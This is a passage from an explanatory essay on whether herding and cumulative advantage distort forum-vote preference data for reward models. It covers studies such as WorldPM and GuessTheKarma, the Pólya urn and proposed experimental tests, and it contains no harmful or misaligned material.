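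Even these figures may be too favorable. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that made up the scores, so any herding his model didn't account for would have raised the estimated quality of lucky articles. He also dropped the term for the displayed score for two of the Reddit sections because it gave implausible results.

The study also leaves out articles that almost nobody saw. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of research on the site, cites Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links when someone first submitted them. Those links succeeded because people posted them again. People don't normally repost a good Stack Exchange answer that readers overlooked.

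A lead can also last longer for an answer than for a link. In the Reddit ranking that Stoddard studied, a link's position depended on the logarithm of its net votes minus a penalty that grew steadily with age, so a link had to keep multiplying its score to hold its place. Stack Exchange's default order, as Dev and colleagues describe it, depends on votes alone, so an early lead can keep an answer on top for years. Stoddard's results may therefore be too optimistic for the pairs in WorldPM.

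A more direct check is to ask people to compare items without showing them any votes. Glenski and colleagues did this with an online game that collected independent judgments on 400 pairs of images, according to Dev and colleagues. Reddit scores did not predict very well which image people preferred. The experiment comes close to testing the labels that a forum dataset would contain, although people may judge images differently from written answers.

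### What the timestamp rule leaves in

The Stanford dataset's timestamp rule deals with the simplest kind of unfair lead, which comes from being posted earlier. Suppose two equally good comments each gain two votes an hour, and one is posted five hours before the other. Ten hours after the first comment, the scores are 20 and 10. WorldPM's rule would label the earlier comment as preferred, while the Stanford rule drops the pair.

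Suppose the later comment is weaker, but a few lucky early votes put it at the top of the page and it stays there. It has both the later timestamp and the higher score, so the rule keeps the pair and labels the weaker comment as preferred.

We can use the two-answer example, in which only one visitor in five reads the lower answer, to estimate roughly how often this might happen. Suppose the earlier comment is better in half of all pairs, and voting continues until one comment is permanently ahead.

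| Earlier comment's lead when the later one appears | Correct labels, all pairs | Correct labels, timestamp rule | Pairs that the rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 53% | 73% | 7% |
| Two votes | 51% | 84% | 1% |

The rule makes the labels much more accurate but discards most of the data. Without it, the label mainly reflects which comment came first. About a quarter of the labels that remain under the rule are still wrong when the head start is one vote. A longer head start makes the remaining labels more reliable, because a weak comment rarely gets enough lucky votes to overcome it. Position bias is probably less extreme on real pages, where more than one reader in five may look at the second comment.

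If the rule works as intended, the later comment is the preferred one in every pair. Late comments may have recognizable features, such as correcting or referring to earlier comments, and a reward model could learn to favor those features because they predict the label. Without the rule, the earlier comment wins 93% of the pairs in the first row, so a model could learn the opposite preference. Either way, posting time could influence the rewards even though the model never sees a timestamp.

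### What reaches the reward model

Both replies in a pair answer the same post, so a popular question can't by itself make one look better than the other. The difference in their votes can still come from luck or from advantages that only some replies have.

In a single forum thread, cumulative advantage can let a random early vote decide which reply gets the most votes. Across millions of threads, these random effects favor different kinds of text and largely cancel out. They act much like the random label errors discussed earlier, which narrow the score gap between better and worse replies but don't reverse it unless most labels are wrong.

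Advantages that recur across many answers don't cancel out. An author's reputation may be one of them, since Stack Exchange displays it beside each answer. To separate reputation from skill, Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered, because answering popular questions earns more reputation. They found that gold badges, the rarest kind, had two to three times the effect of silver or bronze ones. If holders of gold badges share a style, a reward model could learn to overrate it. Some of that preference would be deserved if skilled authors also share the style. Skill may also influence which questions people choose to answer, in which case the method wouldn't fully separate it from reputation.

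WorldPM shows that a reward model readily picks up a simple feature that correlates with votes. Longer replies tend to get more upvotes, and early in training the model relied on length more than the votes justified. It was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer reply had won, but only 57% of pairs in which the shorter reply had won. More data and larger models reduced this dependence. A reward model could also pick up signs of quick posting or high reputation, but that is an inference, because Wang and colleagues tested only length and formatting.

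They did test whether the size of the lead matters, by training separate models on pairs with narrow and wide differences in votes.

| Difference in net votes | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| 3–5 | 62.6% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 62.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

If every vote were an independent judgment of quality, a lead of 11 votes should be much more reliable than a lead of one. But the models trained on wide leads were not consistently better. Cumulative advantage could explain this, because a narrow lead may attract more votes and become a wide one, whatever the quality of the post. Reward models also tolerate noisy labels, however, so narrow leads could be much less reliable without making the models much worse.

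Wang and colleagues also used an existing reward model to find pairs where it disagreed with the votes. Models trained on those pairs alone scored far below chance on the benchmarks, and reversing these models' verdicts gave about the same accuracy as training on the other pairs. They argue that such disagreements reflect genuine preferences and shouldn't count as noise. The result doesn't settle that, because a model trained on pairs selected for contradicting a reward model will tend to rank responses the opposite way, whether the contradictions come from taste or from lucky leads.

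The worst result for forum votes comes from Rosset and colleagues. They trained a 220-million-parameter model on upvotes alone and tested it on pairs of AI answers to difficult research questions. Its choices matched the majority view of at least three people 38.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model trained on upvotes and several kinds of constructed pairs, such as accurate answers against deliberately corrupted ones, matched the majority 66.8% of the time.

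Random errors in the votes would pull agreement towards 50%, not below it, so the model must have learned something that led it to prefer the wrong answers here. Rosset and colleagues suggest differences in style between human and AI answers, noise in the votes, and a lack of irrelevant answers in the forum data. Style looks the most likely, because adding irrelevant answers to the training data lowered agreement to 34.2%, but adding pairs of AI-written answers as well raised it to 56.5%, even though the forum votes were still included. They mention position bias and "rich get richer" voting as known problems but didn't test either, so the low agreement shouldn't be attributed to cumulative advantage.

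WorldPM's results also show that forum votes don't always produce such a poor model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs predicted 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, slightly more than an established open reward model (60.2%). Arena voters don't see earlier votes on the answers, so preferences learned from a ranked page evidently carry over to independent judgments to some extent. Training on the same number of Reddit pairs gave only 55.1%, but Reddit differs from Stack Exchange in its topics and users as well as in how it displays votes.

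When trained on the full 15 million pairs, larger models became steadily better at spotting flawed answers and at recognizing correct ones in mathematics and code, but not at predicting subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that a conflict over style is the cause. Differences in taste between forum users and other voters could also explain the result, as could an inherited advantage for certain kinds of reply, but these tests can't distinguish that advantage from the other causes.

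One way to look for cumulative advantage is to check what else predicts the votes. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including votes on Stack Exchange answers and on Reddit stories and jokes. They tried to identify misleading predictors, including information from outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted. Models trained on the full texts still predicted preferences better than written criteria and computer programs did, and community votes were the hardest preferences to put into words.

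Spangher and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that groups of people share tastes they can't fully articulate. Pure luck can't explain the gap, since a model can't predict luck from the text. But if certain kinds of writing got more exposure and the checks missed this, that advantage could contribute to the gap.

Developers rarely train reward models on forum votes alone. Wang and colleagues trained WorldPM further on ordinary preference data, which may weaken whatever it had inherited from the forum. In Alibaba's own RLHF tests, a chatbot trained with the resulting reward model scored 64.5 on code and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 for a chatbot whose reward model was not trained on forum votes. Forum votes can therefore improve a finished chatbot despite their flaws. The scores don't measure whether the chatbot also learned to favor the kinds of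 answer that tend to get an early lead.

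## How could cumulative advantage be detected in preference data?

Vote totals, however lopsided, can't reveal cumulative advantage, because differences in quality can produce the same totals. A convincing test needs either a separate vote on the same answers or a random change in what voters see. Public preference datasets rarely include either. For forum votes, the most practical option is probably to ask new people to judge old pairs of answers without seeing the scores.

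### An urn that imitates quality

Suppose 100 people vote on two answers and A wins by 90 to 10. A may be much better, or the answers may be equally good and A may have won the first few votes by luck. The Pólya urn, a model from the 1920s, describes the second possibility precisely. The urn starts with one ball for each answer, in different colors. For each vote, someone draws a ball at random, counts it for that answer, and puts it back with another ball of the same color. The raters in the earlier example who copy a visible tally follow the same rule.

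The votes A, A, B have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The votes A, B, A have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12.

Now suppose that nobody sees the tally and that answers really do differ in quality. Each pair has a fixed chance p that a voter picks A, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common. Votes on a pair are independent, so A, A, B has probability p²(1 − p). The average over all values of p is

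∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

A, B, A gives the same integral, so these three votes are exactly as likely as they were in the urn.

The match holds for sequences of any length. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) derives it from exchangeability, the property that a sequence's probability depends on how many votes each answer gets but not on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, draws from the urn are equivalent to independent votes with a randomly chosen p. Starting with more balls preserves this equivalence and changes only how likely each value of p is. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the formula.

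Collecting more pairs doesn't help either. After 100 votes, all 101 possible totals are equally likely under both explanations, so about 22% of pairs end with a margin of at least 90 to 10. An early lead also predicts later votes equally well. If A wins the first three votes, it has an 80% chance of winning the fourth in both cases, in the urn because A now has four of the five balls, and with independent votes because three wins are evidence that A is better. A reward model should score A higher only in the second case, but the votes have the same distribution in both.

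### What the order of votes can add

Real voters may not follow the urn's rule exactly, in which case the order of votes does carry some information. In the earlier formula for popularity signals, people respond to each answer's share of the votes raised to a power r, and the urn is the case r = 1. Suppose two equally good answers, A and B, each start with one imaginary vote, and A wins two of the first three real votes.

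| Strength of the signal (r) | A, A, B | A, B, A | B, A, A | Histories needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent votes) or 1 (urn) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 34.1% | 32.9% | 32.9% | About 29,000 |
| 2 | 28.6% | 35.7% | 35.7% | About 770 |

The last column shows how many such histories would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People seem to respond to counts alone with an r below 1, where the difference is very small. Some orders could also be more common even without feedback, for example if experts vote early and casual readers later.

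Longer histories contain more information, and two studies have tried to use it. Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, modelled helpfulness votes on Amazon and Stack Exchange. In their model, a vote against a clear majority is stronger evidence about quality than a vote that agrees with it. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, added the answer's position:

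P(vote is positive) = σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D)),

where q is the answer's quality, R the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L its relative length and D its place on the page. The constants λ and β measure herding and position bias.

Liu and colleagues compared rankings based on q with helpfulness ratings by the language model GPT-4o. In about three quarters of the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, the q rankings matched these ratings better than rankings by votes or by the 2016 model did. The match was still weak. On the politics site, for instance, the rank correlation rose from 0.08 to only 0.26.

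This is useful for ranking answers, but it doesn't test for herding separately. The formula adjusts for earlier votes, position and length together, so a better ranking doesn't show which adjustment helped. Liu and colleagues also assume that length is the only feature that affects both how the site displays an answer and how people vote on it. If a clear opening sentence attracts both early and later votes, the model may count its appeal as herding.

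### Running the same vote twice

Cumulative advantage can be tested by randomly assigning voters to two or more separate worlds. Liu and colleagues call such parallel universes infeasible on interactive sites, but experiments such as the Music Lab have created them this way.

If quality alone determines the shares and every value of p is equally common, A's shares in the two worlds have a correlation of n / (n + 2) across pairs, where n is the number of votes per world. The correlation is 0.71 with five votes and 0.98 with 100. In the urn, it is zero because early luck in one world is independent of early luck in the other.

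A low correlation isn't enough, though, since equally good answers would also have unrelated shares without any feedback. A better statistic compares the gap between the worlds with the gap expected by chance:

z² = (s₁ − s₂)² / [s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are A's shares in the two worlds, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes, and s is A's share of all the votes combined.

Suppose A wins 70 of 100 votes in one world and 45 of 100 in the other. Then s is 0.575, and z² is 0.0625 / 0.0049, or about 12.8. If votes are independent, z² averages about 1 whatever the quality of the answers. A single high value could still occur by chance, but the average across 100 pairs would exceed 1.3 only about one time in 40. In the urn model, with 100 votes per world, the average would be about 37.

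If each person votes on many pairs, the z² values are not independent. A control group that votes without seeing tallies is then a safer benchmark than the theoretical value of 1.

### Planting a vote or moving an answer

Randomizing the first vote, as in the news-site experiment, allows a test with only one world. For each pair, a coin toss decides which answer gets a planted vote before real voting begins. The test statistic is that answer's share of the real votes minus one half. Because the toss is random, answers with a planted vote are no better or worse on average than their rivals, so the statistic's expected value is zero if voters ignore the tally.

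In the urn model, a planted vote gives one answer two balls to the other's one, so that answer gets two thirds of the later votes on average. About 70 pairs with one real vote each would be enough to detect this effect with 80% probability. If the planted vote raised the share to only 55%, the test would need about 780 pairs.

A positive result shows herding. To test for cumulative advantage as well, researchers can randomly assign some pairs to show a live count and the rest to show a count frozen at its starting value. If the answers are equally good and voters follow the urn's rule, the answer with the planted vote averages two thirds of the next 100 votes under both displays. But the standard deviation of its share across pairs is about 24 percentage points with the live count and about 5 with the frozen one. Because the assignment is random, differences in quality can't explain the extra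 spread.

Sites that sort by votes can also test the effect of position by randomizing the order of two answers for a short time, then returning to sorting by votes. The test statistic is the number of votes gained *after* the random period by the answers that had been placed on top, minus the number gained by those placed below.

Suppose two answers each win a vote from 40% of their readers, and every visitor reads the top answer but only one in five reads the lower one. Over 20 visits with A on top, A gets eight votes on average and B gets 1.6. If the site then sorts by votes, A almost always starts on top and gets about 40 votes from the next 100 visitors, while B gets about eight. If the site shows each visitor a random order, both get about 24. Position bias alone therefore creates a gap that stops growing once the order is random, whereas cumulative advantage keeps widening it.

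All these tests work best with the site's cooperation. Dev and colleagues point out that outside researchers often can't run experiments on real platforms.

### A parallel-worlds test with AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with language models. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

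For each of 13 language models, the researchers created one world of 1,440 agents who saw no recommendation counts, and 16 worlds of 720 agents who saw the counts. Eight of those 16 worlds listed songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first. For every model, outcomes differed more between worlds with counts than between random halves of the world without them.

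The researchers also correlated songs' shares among later agents with their shares among the first 30 agents in the same world. The table shows these correlations for a few of the populations, along with how closely songs' shares in worlds with counts matched their shares in the independent world.

| Population | Random order: match with independent choices | Random order: match with first 30 | Sorted: match with independent choices | Sorted: match with first 30 |
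|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab visitors | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | Over 0.99 |

A close match between later agents' choices and those of the first 30 is weak evidence of cumulative advantage by itself, because the two would also agree if quality determined both. But if earlier choices didn't influence later ones, the choices of 1,440 independent agents should predict later choices at least as well as those of the first 30. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the independent agents' choices were a much worse predictor, and in the sorted worlds later agents almost perfectly reproduced whatever the first 30 had happened to favor.

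The comparison with people is less reliable. Thirty Music Lab visitors made about 40 downloads, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations, so the human figures for early choices are noisier. The people also heard real songs, while the agents read lyrics.

More capable models tended to herd less. When the songs were sorted by popularity, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. In the Music Lab, people's later choices had corrected early mistakes, but Hashemi and colleagues found little sign that the models' later choices did the same.

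The experiment shows that such a test is practical, and it gives a good reason not to show AI judges one another's votes. But the agents chose from a long list instead of comparing two answers, and nobody trained a reward model on the results. Two arXiv searches found no test of cumulative advantage in reward-model training data, though one may exist elsewhere.

### Which existing data permit a test?

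| Source | Votes on the same pair | Can the existing votes show cumulative advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Often one to five, hidden from other raters | No, but they can serve as a control group without feedback |
| Public arenas | Usually one | No, because there is no later vote to influence |
| Forums | Sometimes hundreds on each answer | Not reliably, because each page has only one history |

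Even a large dataset can lack a series of votes on the same two answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* contains 128,287 comparisons between 53 models, an average of about 93 for each possible pair of models, but the prompts almost never recur across model pairs.

An arena could still run a test on whole models by choosing some at random, showing them more often for a month, and checking whether their win rates rise as well as their vote totals.

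Forum answers can have enough votes but no second history, and new votes on the same answers can partly make up for that.

### Judging forum pairs again

The closest existing example is *GuessTheKarma*, the image game that Dev and colleagues cite. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) showed players two images from Reddit, placed left and right at random. Players said which one they preferred and guessed which had scored higher before seeing the scores. About 50 players judged each pair.

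A majority of players chose the image with the higher Reddit score in 68.0% of pairs. This share rose to almost 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its section of Reddit and the other was in the bottom half. Individual preferences matched the order of the Reddit scores only 54.0% of the time.

The experiment shows that Reddit scores are a rough guide to these players' preferences, but it can't establish why the two differ. Glenski and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to social influence and the way sites display posts. Chance could also contribute, since an image that 54% of people prefer still loses a vote among 50 players about a quarter of the time. Many players also came from a forum about games, and they judged images months or years after people had posted them, so their tastes may have differed from those of the original voters.

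A test for cumulative advantage would also need to know which answer led early. Researchers could take pairs of Stack Exchange answers with known voting histories and remove the scores, authors' names, badges and dates. Members of the same forum who had never seen the page would then judge each pair in random order. The test statistic would be

(early leader's share of later forum votes) − (early leader's share of blind votes).

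The forum share here counts only votes for either of the two answers. The table shows the expected results when the early leader is the answer that won at least two of the first three votes.

| What produced the forum votes | Early leader's share of later forum votes | Its share of blind votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes, equally good answers | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Independent votes, every value of p equally common | 70% | 70% | 0 |
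| Pólya urn, equally good answers | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The last two rows have identical forum votes and differ only in their blind votes. A clearly positive difference would therefore suggest that early leads had attracted votes the answers would not have earned on their own. The evidence would be stronger if the difference were larger for answers that had spent longer at the top of the page.

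It still wouldn't prove herding, because forum voters and blind raters may want different things. Someone with a broken program may upvote whichever answer fixes it, while a blind rater may prefer the clearer explanation. To test for herding directly, researchers could show the early forum score to a random half of the new raters. The two halves would have similar tastes and the same instructions, so any difference in their ratings beyond chance would come from seeing the score.

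### How noisy is a single vote?

People often disagree with their own earlier choices, and a blind test has to allow for this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten paid participants to judge pairs of AI answers to their own questions, then repeat the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. (It is a coincidence that GuessTheKarma has the same percentage.)

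| First judgment | Preferred the same answer three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range should be wider because only ten people took part. Participants could also rate two answers as about the same, so some of the failures to repeat a choice may have been ties rather than reversals.

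If all the failures were reversals and every pair were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that people choose their usual favorite about 80% of the time, because two votes then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes would therefore disagree on 32% of pairs, even without herding or position bias. So if one forum vote and one blind vote per pair disagreed 32% of the time, that would not be evidence of cumulative advantage.

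Using several blind raters makes each pair's result more reliable. If each rater chooses the shared favorite 80% of the time, the majority of five raters does so 94% of the time. But a test that averages over many pairs doesn't need a reliable result for each one. Suppose the early leader's share of forum votes is five percentage points higher than its share of blind votes, and each pair has 20 later forum votes. Detecting the difference would take about 80 pairs with 20 blind raters each, or about 820 pairs with one blind rater each. Using one rater per pair takes roughly half as many blind votes.

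However, adding more raters can't fix a difference in care between forum voters and blind raters. If forum voters choose the better answer 90% of the time and hurried blind raters choose it only 80% of the time, a better answer that led early will show a ten-point difference between the groups even if early votes didn't influence later ones. Showing the score to a random half of the raters avoids this problem too, because both halves are equally hurried.

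### What a dataset has to record

Most of these tests would be cheap if datasets kept a record of what each voter saw.

| Field | Why a test needs it |
|---|---|
| A permanent label for each prompt and answer | To find repeated votes on the same pair |
| An anonymous label for each voter | To avoid treating one person's many votes as independent |
| The time of each vote, including changed votes | To separate early votes from later ones |
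| The position of every answer on the voter's screen | To separate position bias from herding |
| The scores, badges and other signals on display | To know which social signals the voter could see |
| Which answers the voter opened or scrolled past, even without voting | To separate attention from judgment |
| The sorting rule and any random assignment, with its probabilities | To identify differences that chance created |

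Records of which answers people didn't read are the hardest to get. Hogg and Lerman logged every vote, every click and the position of every story, but had to estimate which stories people had looked at. Liu and colleagues had no data on people who read an answer and didn't vote, so they left those cases out.

Recording the sorting rule could also provide a natural experiment. When two answers have the same score, the site has to put one first. Lee and colleagues didn't know how Stack Exchange breaks ties, although they note that the choice has a large effect early in voting. If a site breaks ties at random and records the order, researchers can compare the later votes for answers placed first with those for answers placed second, without planting votes or changing the page.
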